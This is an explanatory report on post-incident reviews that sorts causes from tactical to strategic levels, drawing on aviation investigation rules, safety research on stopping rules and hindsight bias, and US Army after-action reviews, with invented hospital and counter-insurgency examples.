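# Tactical and strategic causes in post-incident reviews

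## What a post-incident review is and the levels at which it can place a cause

A post-incident review is an organised inquiry into a failure or near-failure to establish what happened, why, and what to change. Armies, airlines, hospitals, power companies, software firms and AI developers hold them. Reviews range from a ten-minute talk among the people who did the job to a public inquiry that lasts for years.

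A post-incident review can place a cause at different levels. After an army loses a battle, one reviewer may find that an officer misread his map. Another may find that the army's doctrine, its official teaching on how to operate, sent him into a kind of fighting his unit could not win. Both findings can be true, but different people have to act on them. The officer's commander can send him on a map-reading course, while only the army's leadership can rewrite doctrine. If the review identifies only the map error, the next officer will go into battle with the same doctrine.

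### The main kinds of review

The after-action review (AAR) is a guided discussion, first developed in the US Army, in which participants compare what they intended with what happened. The unit that did the task holds the review during the event or soon after. *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (US Army, 2013) describes it as a professional discussion of a training event through which soldiers find out for themselves what happened and how to do better. A newer Army circular, announced in *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), keeps the focus on task standards and extends the practice to combat. Firefighters, governments and private companies have also adopted the AAR, according to *After Action Reviews*, a guide from the US National Wildfire Coordinating Group.

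Specialist bodies, usually public ones, investigate accidents in which they had no part. Aviation has the most settled rules. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the state where an aircraft crashes opens the inquiry. *Accident Investigation*, a fact sheet from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, says that this state has thirty days to file a preliminary report and should publish a final report within twelve months if possible. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the sole objective is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. UK legislation repeats the rule in nearly the same words in *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*.

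Root cause analysis (RCA) is a family of procedures that work back from an event to the causes whose removal should prevent a recurrence. Safety or quality staff at a hospital or industrial plant typically run an RCA in the weeks after a serious event. The textbook chapter *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* describes two steps. Analysts first separate the factors that made a difference from the background, and then separate the root causes that threaten future safety from the factors specific to the incident.

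A software postmortem is a written account of an outage or a security failure. The engineers who run the service usually write it within days and include a timeline, an explanation and a list of repairs. Many firms call theirs "blameless", which means the engineers describe what people did without proposing to punish anyone.

A public inquiry follows a disaster or a scandal that has shaken confidence in an institution. A government sets it up and appoints a chair from outside, often a judge, who hears witnesses and reports after months or years. Its purpose is to establish the facts in public and recommend changes, sometimes to the law.

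### Five levels of cause

A five-step scale makes it possible to compare what such different reviews find.

1. Equipment and acts at the scene: a valve sticks, or an operator presses the wrong button.
2. Local conditions and supervision: the shift is short of people, the light is poor, a supervisor signs the sheet without looking.
3. The organisation's procedures, incentives and resources: the manual omits a step, or managers earn bonuses for speed.
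4. The organisation's strategy or doctrine: its leaders have chosen an aim, a method or a degree of risk, and everyone below works within that choice.
5. Law, regulation and market outside the organisation: a statute, a licence condition or a price leaves it few alternatives.

Causes at levels 1 and 2 are tactical because people can correct them without changing what the organisation is trying to do. A cause at level 4 is strategic, meaning a standing decision about aims, methods or accepted risk made before the event. Levels 4 and 5 together cover the policy-level factors, which only top management, a regulator or a government can change. Level 3 lies between the tactical and the strategic, since a department head can often rewrite a procedure but usually needs someone more senior to provide a larger budget.

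The vocabulary comes from the military, whose usage fits the scale only roughly. The U.S. Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), distinguishes four levels of warfare. At the tactical level, forces plan and fight battles and engagements. At the operational level, headquarters plan campaigns, set objectives for the fighting units and give them resources. At the theater strategic level, regional commanders turn national aims into a strategy for their region, and at the national strategic level, the government sets policy goals. Tactical warfare corresponds to cause levels 1 and 2, operational warfare mostly to level 3, and theater strategy to level 4. National strategy belongs at level 5 if the army is the organisation under review, because the government is outside and above it.

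Army writers describe these levels as conceptual and without finite limits, and note that some commanders work at more than one. The number of levels has also changed. *Levels of Failure* (LeFever, 2020) traces the operational level to the Army's 1982 manual and argues that the three-level model built on it poorly represents the relation between tactics and national policy. *Operations Change the Army's Approach to Sustainment* (Jones, 2025) recounts how the 2022 manual split the strategic level in two. *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)* (Maxwell, 2025) introduces the newer edition that followed in March 2025.

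Doctrine is the most confusing case because it may be about tactics. A faulty drill for crossing a river concerns a few dozen soldiers and one riverbank, but if the army teaches it to every unit, the fault is a level 4 cause because no platoon can correct it alone. The level of a cause depends on who has the power to change it, whereas levels of warfare classify activities by the scale of their aims.

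### What it means to call something a cause

Calling a condition a cause of a failure means claiming that the failure would have been less likely had the condition been different. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates air, sea and rail accidents, sets out a stricter definition in *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008). A factor contributed if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, the harm would probably have been smaller, or another contributing factor would probably have been absent. "Probably" means a likelihood above 66 per cent.

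The test needs some common sense. A train driver arrives ten minutes late for work, so his train leaves late, and it hits a bus at a level crossing. If he had been on time, the train would have missed the bus, but ATSB investigators would not list his lateness, because leaving late does not make a train more dangerous. They also exclude factors with no meaningful relation to the event. For example, if a crew takes off in a crosswind above the airline's limit and hits objects that maintenance workers left on the runway, breaching the limit was dangerous but does not explain the collision.

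Under this definition, a failure can have several causes at more than one level. When a Boeing 747 ran off the end of a wet runway at Bangkok in 1999, ATSB investigators found that several flight crew actions and heavy rain on the approach had contributed. They also found weaknesses in the airline's risk assessment and in its procedures and training for landing on water-affected runways. The crew's actions belong at level 1, the rain at level 2 and the airline's shortcomings at level 3. If any of these had been different, the aircraft would probably have stopped in time or the crew would have flown the approach differently. Which of them was the "real" cause is a question about responsibility or remedies.

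Higher causes rest on longer chains of inference. The ATSB judges each factor by its link to the next one, without requiring a probable connection to the accident. It gives the example of a ship's grounding traced back through a sequence of factors to a shift roster. If such a chain has three independent links and investigators are two-thirds sure of each, the chance that the whole chain holds is 8 in 27, or about 30 per cent. The ATSB accepts that the relation to the accident generally weakens as investigators move away from it, but defends the method because its purpose is to find hazards worth removing. Australia's civil aviation regulator objected to both the model and the standard of proof after the ATSB used them to investigate a fatal 2005 crash near Lockhart River. AeroSafety World (2008) reported that two independent assessments, one of them by a state coroner, found most of the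 criticism unwarranted. The ATSB's defence is sound for prevention, but a regulator that wanted to punish someone would need to show much more.

### One drug error at five levels

The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, repeatedly asks "why?" about a single injury in its *Guidance on investigating and analysing human and organisational factors aspects of incidents* (2008). An operator reaches into a new pipe-cutting machine and badly injures a hand. The shallowest answer blames the operator, and the remedy is discipline. The deepest answer is that the company needed the machine quickly and its buyers failed to notice that it lacked a safety interlock, so the remedy is a better procurement procedure. The Institute's scale has five levels, like the one used in this report. But its fifth level is a company procedure, which is only level 3 in this report, so an investigator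 could work through all five without considering strategy or law.

An invented hospital case illustrates all the levels. A patient under anaesthetic is due an anti-sickness drug. The syringe is labelled as that drug but contains a muscle relaxant. The patient stops breathing, and the team takes several minutes to understand why.

| Level | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nurse put the wrong label on the syringe, and the anaesthetist injected the contents | Retrain the nurse and remind staff to keep the ampoule beside the syringe |
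| 2 | She was preparing two drugs on one tray late in a long day, and her supervisor had sent the second checker elsewhere | Allow one drug on the tray at a time and keep a second checker in the room |
| 3 | The hospital had no written rule on second checks, stored the two look-alike ampoules side by side and took no action on earlier near-misses | Write the rule, separate the stock and give a pharmacist time to follow up near-misses |
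| 4 | To save money, the board had decided that staff would fill all syringes by hand, and had accepted the risk of mix-ups | Reopen the decision and buy factory-filled syringes for the most dangerous drugs |
| 5 | A national purchasing rule made public hospitals buy the cheapest licensed version of each drug, whatever its packaging | Change the rule so that buyers can pay for distinct labels and filled syringes |

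Each row passes the test for a cause. The patient would probably have received the right drug if a second person had checked it, or if the ampoules had been easier to tell apart. Retraining the nurse would protect only her patients, and only while she stays, whereas a new purchasing rule would protect patients in every public hospital in the country. The new rule may also take years, and its link to this patient's case is the weakest of the five, since a tired nurse can still mislabel a distinctive ampoule. The hospital's reviewers can name the purchasing rule as a cause, but they cannot change it.

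Listing a decision in the table as a cause means only that it made the error more likely, not that anyone decided badly. The board may have spent the money it saved on intensive-care nurses who prevented more deaths than filled syringes would have. The listing still gives the board a reason to reconsider the trade-off using the new evidence.

### Depth and thoroughness

Depth is how high on the scale a review places causes that its evidence can support. Thoroughness is how much detail the reviewers gather. In *Accident investigation*, Gall, main author of the Energy Institute's guidance, draws this distinction between investigation, which establishes what happened, and analysis, which makes sense of it. He warns that analysis suffers if the investigation is poor, but that a good investigation does not guarantee any analysis. He cites an incident report that gave "human error" as both the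 immediate cause and the root cause.

A review of the syringe case could be thorough but shallow. Reviewers could interview thirty people, reconstruct the afternoon second by second, write two hundred pages and conclude that the nurse should take more care. A pharmacist who wrote one page on the look-alike ampoules and the purchasing rule would go deeper, but without the interviews nobody could tell whether she was right.

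Forms and checklists do not ensure a deep investigation either. Gall describes a reporting form that includes a tick box for "lack of skill or knowledge" as a root cause. An investigator can tick this box without asking why a supervisor gave the task to someone without the skill, or why the company never assessed competence after training. Gall reports that the most experienced investigators rarely use a formal method, and instead work with large sheets of paper and coloured pens and are willing to keep asking questions.

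The standard of proof can also keep findings shallow, however thorough the investigation. Before the ATSB adopted its present definition, it listed "significant factors", which its investigators generally took to mean factors with a certain or near-certain relation to the accident. Technical faults and pilots' actions could meet that standard but organisational conditions seldom could, so most reports listed only factors close in time to the event, even where the text discussed others. The standard worked as a stopping rule, a criterion for ending the search for earlier causes, although nobody had adopted it for that purpose.

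### When the tactical finding is the right one

Sometimes the strategy is sound but someone carries it out wrongly. At 6.20 in the evening on 28 August 2003, parts of south London and Kent lost electricity. National Grid, which ran the transmission network, counted 410,000 customers cut off, while the regulator counted 476,000 (Ofgem, 2004). The trade magazine Building reported that two of the four lines that normally serve the area were out for maintenance when problems arose on the rest of the system. When power flows shifted, a protection relay, which disconnects a circuit if it detects a fault, tripped although the circuit had no fault. Harrison (2003), in *One wrong fuse caused worst power blackout in a decade*, reported that this knocked out three of the area's four substations. In 2001, contractors had fitted a 1-ampere relay instead of the 5-ampere one specified.

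The specification was correct, and the blackout happened because it was not followed. National Grid then examined its other similar relays, around 40,000, and found none faulty, according to the Energy Institute. The company also found that the commissioning engineers had the right training, authorisation and experience. A reviewer would therefore have no basis for naming a strategic cause here.

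Heathrow Airport lost power after a substation fire in 2025. Its managers knew that a power failure could badly disrupt operations, but they had rated the total loss of one of the airport's three supply points as a "high-impact, low-probability event", according to the official report as quoted by the Energy Institute. The investigators recommended a new configuration so that losing one supply point would no longer affect the whole airport. Better workmanship might have prevented the fire, but the airport would have depended just as heavily on each supply point.

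The London finding also has weaknesses. Eight days after the blackout, a second incident on National Grid's system cut power in the West Midlands, and the independent consultants PB Power (2004) investigated the two together. Two failures so close together make it harder to treat either as an isolated event. The claim that the network was "modern, well-invested, well-maintained" came from a company spokesman, whom Public Finance (2003) quoted within days of the blackout, before any investigator had reported. The Energy Institute accepts that a contractor made the error, but asks why the commissioning documents did not show the relay's rating more clearly and whether the same problem had affected other documents. These are level 3 questions, and their likely remedies are clearer paperwork and an independent check by someone who does not rely on the fitter's copy. National Grid could adopt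 both without changing how it plans its network.

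## Why the search for causes stops where it does

The ATSB's old standard of proof was an unintended stopping rule. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued that every investigation has a stopping rule, because nothing in the events shows where to stop looking for causes. He made this argument in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990) and restated it in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, where he called the rule "pragmatic".

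### Rasmussen's argument

Rasmussen starts from the fact that a causal chain has no natural end. Suppose a pipe bursts because it has corroded. Nobody had replaced it because the plant had put off maintenance, which it did because gas prices were low. An investigator can always ask "why?" once more, so something outside the chain has to end the questioning.

According to Rasmussen, people usually stop looking for causes when they reach a familiar explanation. *Stop Rules* (2026), an article by the diving-safety training firm The Human Diver, retells his example of a house fire. Where houses are wooden and wiring is exposed, people accept "a short circuit caused the fire" at once. Where houses are brick, people given the same explanation ask why the fuse did not blow, even though the fire may be identical.

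Where an investigator stops also depends on the purpose of the inquiry. An investigator who wants to assign responsibility stops at a person who made a mistake and could have acted otherwise, while one who wants to prevent the next accident stops at a familiar cause with a known cure. Two competent investigators can therefore follow the same chain of causes and stop at different points without either misreading the evidence.

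People can only correct causes they have the power to change. Dien, Dechy and Guillaume (2012) develop this point in *Accident investigation: From searching direct causes to finding in-depth causes*, using Rasmussen's later model of a hazardous activity as a stack of layers, from the work itself up through management and the company to regulators and government. Analysts usually belong to one layer and tend to stop at causes for which they can propose a correction. For example, an analyst in a plant's management may set aside a cause that only corporate headquarters could remove.

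If each of these steps holds, a review will tend to stop at the limits of the authority of whoever ordered it, even if nobody hides anything. In the invented syringe error from the previous section, a ward manager's review would probably stop at the missing second checker, and a hospital director's at the look-alike ampoules stored side by side. Only the board would be likely to examine its own decision to have staff fill syringes by hand. The national purchasing rule would appear in all three reports as background, if it appeared at all.

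Rasmussen's argument implies that different bodies will find different causes for the same accident. In 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, killed two workers. According to Dien and colleagues, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins compared the investigations that followed and found that the company and the courts had identified different causes. He then investigated the accident himself and identified a third set. This fits the argument but cannot prove it, because the company also had a legal interest in the answer, which would have pushed its investigators in the same direction as their limited authority.

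### What investigators look for

An investigator's assumptions affect a search from the start, before any stopping rule applies. In 2009 Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel published a comparison of eight accident investigation manuals and summed up their conclusion as "what you look for is what you find". A manual contains a model of how accidents happen, and the model determines which facts an investigator collects. An investigator who sees an accident as a chain of events, like falling dominoes, will look for the first event. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, notes in its *Loss Prevention Bulletin* that such models are rarely explicit, so investigators may not know they have adopted one.

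All eight manuals used models in which several lines of cause combine to produce the accident, and they generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012) describe the usual procedure in *Olycksutredning och sedan?* ("Accident investigation, and then what?"), a later report on the project. The investigator asks whether the people involved had a real chance to act correctly, and then how the obstacles arose, for example through decisions higher in the organisation. The manuals gave strong support for analysis and report-writing but weaker and more uneven support for designing remedies, introducing them and checking the results. An investigator who followed one faithfully could reach level 3 or 4 and then have little help deciding what to recommend.

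Many organisations had no set method for investigating accidents. Dien and colleagues cite a 2001 survey of 49 organisations in 15 European countries, mostly public authorities and industrial companies. Sixty-nine per cent had an internal procedure for investigating accidents, but only 20 per cent recommended a specific method. Respondents named 14 methods, eight of which were each named by only one organisation. Some were not accident investigation methods, and none was designed to analyse an organisation. Only nine of the 49 said they would look for expertise in human behaviour when choosing an investigator. The survey is old and its sample leaned towards the Nordic countries, but Dien and colleagues had seen little sign of improvement by 2012.

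In Britain, Henderson and colleagues similarly reported in 2001 that companies rarely used an established method. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, says that many investigators stop gathering evidence too early, often because they believe they have found "the cause". Some concentrate on individuals' errors and never examine how the company manages safety. RoSPA adds that most businesses decide how far to investigate by the severity of the injury, which is often a matter of luck. A near miss that reveals a dangerous policy may therefore get less attention than an accident that breaks someone's leg but shows nothing new.

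### What investigators said ended their search

For *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010) interviewed 22 investigators in Sweden, mostly in 2007, about how they worked. Six worked in healthcare, four on road accidents, three each in rail, shipping and nuclear power, and three at the national work environment authority. The researchers compared these accounts with an ideal in which an investigator first identifies the causes of an accident and then devises a remedy for each.

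Many of the investigations stopped at what the researchers call "preventable causes", the level at which a practical remedy was currently available. According to The Human Diver, investigators most often said they stopped once they could formulate a remedial action. Rasmussen had predicted something close to this. Hutchinson's summary of the paper also lists stopping rules that had less to do with the accident. Some investigators stopped once they had described the chain of events, had gone three steps up from the event, or had about five remedies.

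Investigators also described obstacles that could end a search before any stopping rule applied. Time and money ran out, and witnesses outside the investigator's own company were hard to reach. Managers did not always welcome criticism, which made their part in events hard to examine. Some investigators chose remedies because they already knew how to carry them out, and some reports supported changes that the organisation was already planning.

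Investigators could also expect resistance to their recommendations after they had finished. Lundberg and colleagues found that recipients objected to the cost, demanded stronger justification, were unwilling to follow the rules or did not think safety very important. Even if an investigation examines a balanced range of factors, its recommendations can become lopsided when the organisation will not accept certain kinds of remedy. The recommendations therefore don't reliably show which causes an investigator recognised. An investigator may have understood a level 4 cause but recommended a new checklist because the organisation might adopt it.

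Twenty-two interviews in one country can help explain why reviews stop where they do, but they cannot show how often reviews stop too low, or how many accidents would have been avoided if they had gone higher. The interviews are useful as an explanation partly because the interviewees were not making a complaint. They believed that they followed the ideal, as Hutchinson notes, and the constraints emerged from their descriptions of the work. The researchers do not treat stopping low as simply a failure. An investigator with three weeks and a small budget may be sensible to choose a modest remedy that somebody will carry out. But readers can be misled if they take the causes in the report for a complete account of why the accident happened.

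### The analysis or the analyst

None of the 22 investigators named poor methods as a constraint, but Dien and colleagues blame the methods as well as the people who use them. They compared standard methods with the most thorough public inquiries and found that the methods usually go back only a few steps before the accident. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia went back 22 years, to the first shuttle launch. An investigator who has only used methods that cover a short time span may not notice what they leave out, and so would not mention it in an interview.

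Even with better methods, the analyst's position and training would limit the search for causes. Engineers in particular often find it hard to think of an organisation as a source of accidents, according to work by Michel Llory that Dien and colleagues cite. They may describe a communication problem in detail and still explain it as somebody's failure to communicate. Companies also have subjects that nobody raises because doing so would hurt morale. An outsider can ask about these subjects more easily, but an insider better understands who holds power and how the organisation reached its present state.

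Evidence from national accident investigation boards suggests that authority is only part of the explanation. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) studied two years of reports from the boards of three Scandinavian countries. The reports concentrated on physical processes, equipment and the actions of the people involved, and paid much less attention to organisational factors, regulators, associations and government. By Rasmussen's argument, these boards should trace causes higher up than a company's own staff would, because they are outside the companies they investigate and can address recommendations to regulators.

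In interviews, Cedergren and Petersen found that the factors in a report typically reflected the investigators' own expertise. A board staffed by pilots and engineers is likely to find causes they understand, even if its powers are wide. Resources matter too. Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues (2010), in *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, surveyed 108 Swedish investigators, who considered themselves rather short of staff and made little use of existing risk analyses and audits. The investigators also differed in how much they saw the "human factor" as the dominant cause of accidents, and a wider remit would do little to broaden the search if an investigator already expects to find a careless operator.

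### Hindsight and the person nearest the event

A reviewer knows the outcome of an incident, which the people involved did not know when they acted. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. A related effect, outcome bias, leads people to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) discuss how knowing the outcome influences whether people call an act an error at all.

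Caplan, Posner and Cheney measured outcome bias among anaesthetists in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They took 21 cases in which patients had come to harm and wrote a second version of each. The care was identical in both versions, but the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other, which the treating doctor could not have known in advance. They asked 112 experienced anaesthetists to rate the care, showing each reviewer only one version of a case. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one.

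Reviewers settle on the operator partly because of outcome bias and partly because the operator's act is so close to the accident. That act is the last point at which someone could have prevented the accident, so it is easy to imagine it going differently. A budget decision made three years before an explosion had many other effects, most of them harmless, and no single moment connects it to the explosion. People also tend to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances, which psychologists call the attribution error. Reiman and Rollenhagen discuss both biases as problems for safety management. They add that people often explain a major accident in a way that fits the theory of safety they already held, so even a disaster may not change their minds.

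Remedies aimed at the operator can make a later review less likely to look for deeper causes. The Columbia board observed that investigators often identify a technical fault and an individual's error, fix the part, and retrain or replace the person. These corrections lead the organisation to believe it has solved the problem.

Hindsight can distort the search for remote causes too. A staffing complaint in an old memo looks like a clear warning to anyone who knows that a disaster followed. At the time, it may have been one of fifty such complaints, and the other forty-nine may not have been followed by a disaster. Dien and colleagues, who want investigators to go further back in an organisation's history, warn them about this distortion.

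### Reason's objection

James Reason, a British psychologist, became the most influential critic of deep investigations after doing more than almost anyone to encourage them. He developed the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. Some holes are errors by people at the scene, and others are latent conditions, weaknesses that designers or managers built into the system long before. According to *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (Young and colleagues, 2004), the ATSB and ICAO endorsed the model, "operator error" became a taboo phrase, and investigators came to see the search for latent conditions as a duty.

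In his 1999 book chapter *Are We Casting the Net Too Widely in Our Search for the Factors Contributing to Errors and Accidents?*, Reason thought that investigators might be. Remote factors such as commercial pressure or a tight budget are present in almost all organisations, whether or not they have accidents, so they are little help in predicting where the next accident will happen. They may also be beyond the control of the people who have to act on the report.

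To see how strong this objection is, suppose that 90 out of 100 chemical plants are under pressure to cut costs, and that three plants explode over ten years, all of them among the 90. Investigators will truthfully report that each of the three was under pressure, but so were 87 plants that did not explode. The risk for a plant under pressure is 3 in 90, or 3.3 per cent, against 3 per cent for a plant chosen at random. Now suppose that five plants had disconnected an alarm, including the three that exploded. The risk for a plant with a disconnected alarm is 3 in 5, or 60 per cent, so a safety manager who can check only one thing should check the alarm.

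"What you look for is what you find" also applies to investigators who look for deep causes. An investigator who believes that every accident has organisational roots will find some, because every organisation has faults. If looking for latent conditions becomes a habit, investigators can blame "safety culture" as automatically as earlier ones blamed the pilot. This may also be less useful than blaming the pilot, who can at least change how he flies.

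Reason's objection shows that we cannot infer that a factor caused an accident just because it was present beforehand. But a widespread factor can still be a cause. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies of patients would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would cause most of the cases, but it would not explain why some people fell ill and others did not. Similarly, cost pressure might be raising the risk at all 90 plants. We cannot tell from the invented figures, because even if pressure made no difference, we would expect only 0.3 explosions in ten years across the ten plants without it. The absence of explosions at those plants is therefore very weak evidence that pressure matters.

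Whether a remote factor caused an accident does not depend on who can change it, and someone outside the hospital may be able to. A health ministry, for example, can rewrite a national purchasing rule, but it will not know that it should unless hospitals report the rule's effects. The objection that nobody can control remote factors is stronger against recommendations, because advice to resist "financial pressure" gives hospital staff nothing specific to do.

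### When a remote factor counts as a cause

To name a remote factor as a cause, an investigator has to trace each link from it to the accident, as the ATSB's test already requires. Reason's objection supports two further requirements. The factor should have weakened the particular defence that failed, since almost any hardship could be said to affect safety in general. The investigator should also compare the case with one where the factor was missing, such as the same plant before the decision or a similar plant where a different decision was made.

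The claim "Budget cuts contributed to the accident" fails this test on its own. But suppose a plant's managers abolished a night inspector's post to save money and recorded the decision in their minutes. The inspector used to test the valve that later stuck. In the five years before the cut, inspectors found the valve sticking four times and freed it. After the cut, nobody tested it at night, and a sister plant that kept its inspector had no such failure. This cut passes the test because an investigator can say which safeguard it removed and what that safeguard used to catch.

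The Columbia case is harder. Foam from the shuttle's fuel tank damaged a wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, killing seven astronauts. Dien and colleagues cite the investigation board's finding that the White House and Congress contributed by cutting NASA's budget without reducing its goals, which led to staff cuts and schedule pressure. This first causal link is convincing, because an agency with less money and the same goals must employ fewer people or work them harder.

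The later links are weaker. Shuttles had shed foam since the earliest flights, before the budget cuts of the 1990s, so the cuts cannot explain why the foam came off. They might explain why managers went on accepting the damage as routine, but an investigator would have to show that shortages of staff or time influenced those decisions. NASA's readiness to keep flying with known damage also seems to be older than the cuts. It lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986 after years of flying with a known defect in the seals of its booster rockets. That standing acceptance of risk is a level 4 cause and is better supported than the budget as a cause, although the budget lies further from the event.

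## The after-action review and the questions it does not ask

The board that investigated the loss of Columbia worked for months and traced decisions back 22 years. A US Army platoon allows 30 to 45 minutes for an after-action review, usually within hours of the event, and discusses only that event. The short format suits the purpose the Army developed it for, but it gives soldiers little chance to examine the orders and doctrine they were following.

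### From the umpire's lecture to the guided discussion

Until the early 1970s, US Army units learned from umpires how well they had done in an exercise. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) describes how an umpire judged whether an assault had succeeded by the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the exercise, the senior umpire gave a lecture, often a negative one. Soldiers resented these lectures and often did not believe them, because they were based largely on opinion.

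Army researchers found a better model in the work of S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist who became an Army historian in the Second World War. Marshall could not reconstruct battles from official records, so he gathered the men as soon as the fighting ended and led them as a group through what had happened. He and his colleagues held more than 2,000 of these interviews in Europe alone.

Historians dispute the conclusions Marshall drew from his material. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he claimed that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical action. The historian Roger Spiller argued in 1988 that Marshall had never systematically collected the data for this figure. *After Action Reviews* (Salter and Klein, 2007), a study for the Army's research institute, notes that critics have also disparaged his efforts because of their limited numbers. These criticisms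 damage his statistics more than his method, because men who fought together can correct one another's memories whatever a historian later does with their answers.

Group discussion became more useful once soldiers had reliable facts to discuss. In 1973 the Army introduced an exercise in which every soldier wore a number on his helmet and had a telescope on his rifle. To "shoot" an opponent, he read the number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. During early trials of such systems, soldiers met on their own initiative to work out what had happened. Army researchers developed the first AARs for these exercises in the mid-1970s.

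The National Training Center in California, where units began fighting mock battles in 1982, made the AAR prominent. Lasers recorded hits, and a highly trained opposing force played the enemy. An exercise for 3,000 to 4,000 troops involved about 600 observer-controllers, experienced soldiers who shadowed the officers and led the reviews (Garvin, 2000, *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*). Soldiers used the practice in war in 1991, when small groups in the Gulf began reviewing their missions in foxholes and around vehicles. In 1993 the Army set out the method in a 31-page training circular, TC 25-20.

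### How the review works

In a squad or platoon, everyone who took part attends the review. In larger units, only commanders and other key people may come, because the rest still have work to do. The facilitator is either the unit's own leader or an outside observer-controller. In its 2013 guide, the U.S. Army tells commanders to choose observer-controllers who can do the tasks themselves and know current doctrine, and to prefer experience to rank.

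The facilitator begins with the ground rules. Anyone with a useful observation must offer it, and soldiers may respectfully disagree with their superiors. Speakers say "the platoon leader" instead of using the lieutenant's name. According to Garvin, facilitators also promise that the discussion will stay in the room and that nobody will use an admitted mistake in a personnel evaluation. Participants should do as much as three-quarters of the talking.

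The group then works through four questions:

1. *What did we set out to do?* The facilitator restates the commander's intent, the tasks and the standard for each task. A standard can be very precise, such as hitting a tank that is moving at 20 miles per hour, at night and 2,000 yards away, 80 per cent of the time.
2. *What actually happened?* Participants reconstruct the events in order. If their memories differ, they can turn to video, laser records or the opposing force.
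3. *Why did it happen?* They look for the reasons why the result differed from the plan, or why it matched.
4. *What are we going to do next time?* They decide what to keep, what to change and who will make each change.

Army guidelines allot a quarter of the time to the first two questions together, a quarter to the third and half to the fourth.

Morrison and Meliza use a fictional tank company to show how this works. One platoon fails to cover another as it crosses open ground, and the enemy destroys the second platoon. In the review, the company establishes that its plan required covering fire, then finds that the covering platoon reached its position late. It then chooses a way to coordinate firing with movement next time. After a review like this, the commander schedules retraining or revises the unit's standing procedures.

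Facilitators often fall short of this ideal. Salter and Klein observed 40 platoon and company AARs at an Army training centre and found that many facilitators gave too much information and turned the discussion into a lecture. They also cite a 1987 analysis of six videotaped reviews, in which researchers counted 1,959 comments and only 354 questions. Most of the questions were about a specific action, not the reasons for it or the goals it served.

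### Where the review narrows

Participants in an AAR need to agree on the mission before they can compare the plan with the result, so the facilitator restates the mission from the commander's orders, which they did not write. Even in a well-run AAR, nobody has to explain why the mission was worth doing. When the group reaches the fourth question, it looks for a better way to carry out the same intent.

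After-action reviews compare a unit's performance with standards drawn from doctrine. The Army publishes performance measures for each task, and facilitators study these and current doctrine before an exercise. In a 2002 manual that Salter and Klein quote, the Army told leaders to guide discussions towards conclusions that were "doctrinally sound, consistent with Army standards, and relevant to the wartime mission". If a platoon followed doctrine exactly and lost, its soldiers might suspect that the doctrine was wrong. A facilitator who applied this instruction strictly would have to steer them away from that conclusion.

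The people present usually cannot change the mission or the doctrine. A sergeant can retrain a squad, and a company commander can rewrite the company's procedures, so they can deal with causes at levels 1 and 2 and some at level 3. Garvin advises participants to concentrate on what they can fix and leave aside external forces, because otherwise the review will have little immediate effect. This is Rasmussen's pragmatic stopping rule turned into advice. It is sensible for a platoon with half an hour for its review, but it means the platoon will rarely examine a level 4 cause.

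Promising privacy has a similar drawback. Soldiers speak more freely if nobody will report their words to a superior, but this also keeps the superior from learning that they doubt his plan. Units can avoid this problem by passing on their conclusions. During the US intervention in Haiti in the 1990s, platoon leaders sent weekly findings to their commanders, and the first unit there wrote up its best practices as "cookbook recipes", which the Army often adopted as doctrine. Units can therefore change doctrine from below, at least on how to carry out a task.

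The weapons searches in Haiti show how much a unit can learn without reconsidering its aim. At first, soldiers had little success clearing guns from suspected rebel strongholds. In one AAR they noted that local people feared the military police's German shepherds, so they put the dogs at the front in the next town. After another, a unit put a woman in command to encourage local women to help. After a third, soldiers approached people in their homes instead of in the street. Garvin reports that cooperation improved and the unit collected more guns. The reviews quickly solved a practical problem, but they could not establish whether collecting guns made the towns safer, or whether frightening residents with dogs did harm that appeared later.

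The four questions do not impose these limits. General Gordon Sullivan, a former Army chief of staff, held regular AARs with his own staff, including some on major policy initiatives. When that group discussed what it had set out to do, the answer was a policy that people in the room had the authority to reconsider. The questions can therefore reach level 4 if the participants have the authority to re-examine their own decisions and are willing to do so.

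### An invented campaign of raids

Suppose an infantry company patrols a district where insurgents carry out 30 attacks in January. Battalion headquarters has ordered the company to raid houses and capture suspected insurgents. The company makes 20 raids a month and holds an AAR after each one. Its soldiers learn to seal off the street before they approach, to bring an interpreter and to check each address against a second source. By June, the share of raids that end in a capture has risen from 40 to 80 per cent.

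Suppose also that each insurgent carries out one attack a month and that each capture removes one insurgent. Every raid, successful or not, angers one relative or neighbour enough to join the insurgents the following month. Nobody else joins or leaves.

| Month | Raids | Success rate | Captures | New recruits | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 40% | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| February | 20 | 50% | 10 | 20 | 42 |
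| March | 20 | 55% | 11 | 20 | 52 |
| April | 20 | 65% | 13 | 20 | 61 |
| May | 20 | 70% | 14 | 20 | 68 |
| June | 20 | 80% | 16 | 20 | 74 |

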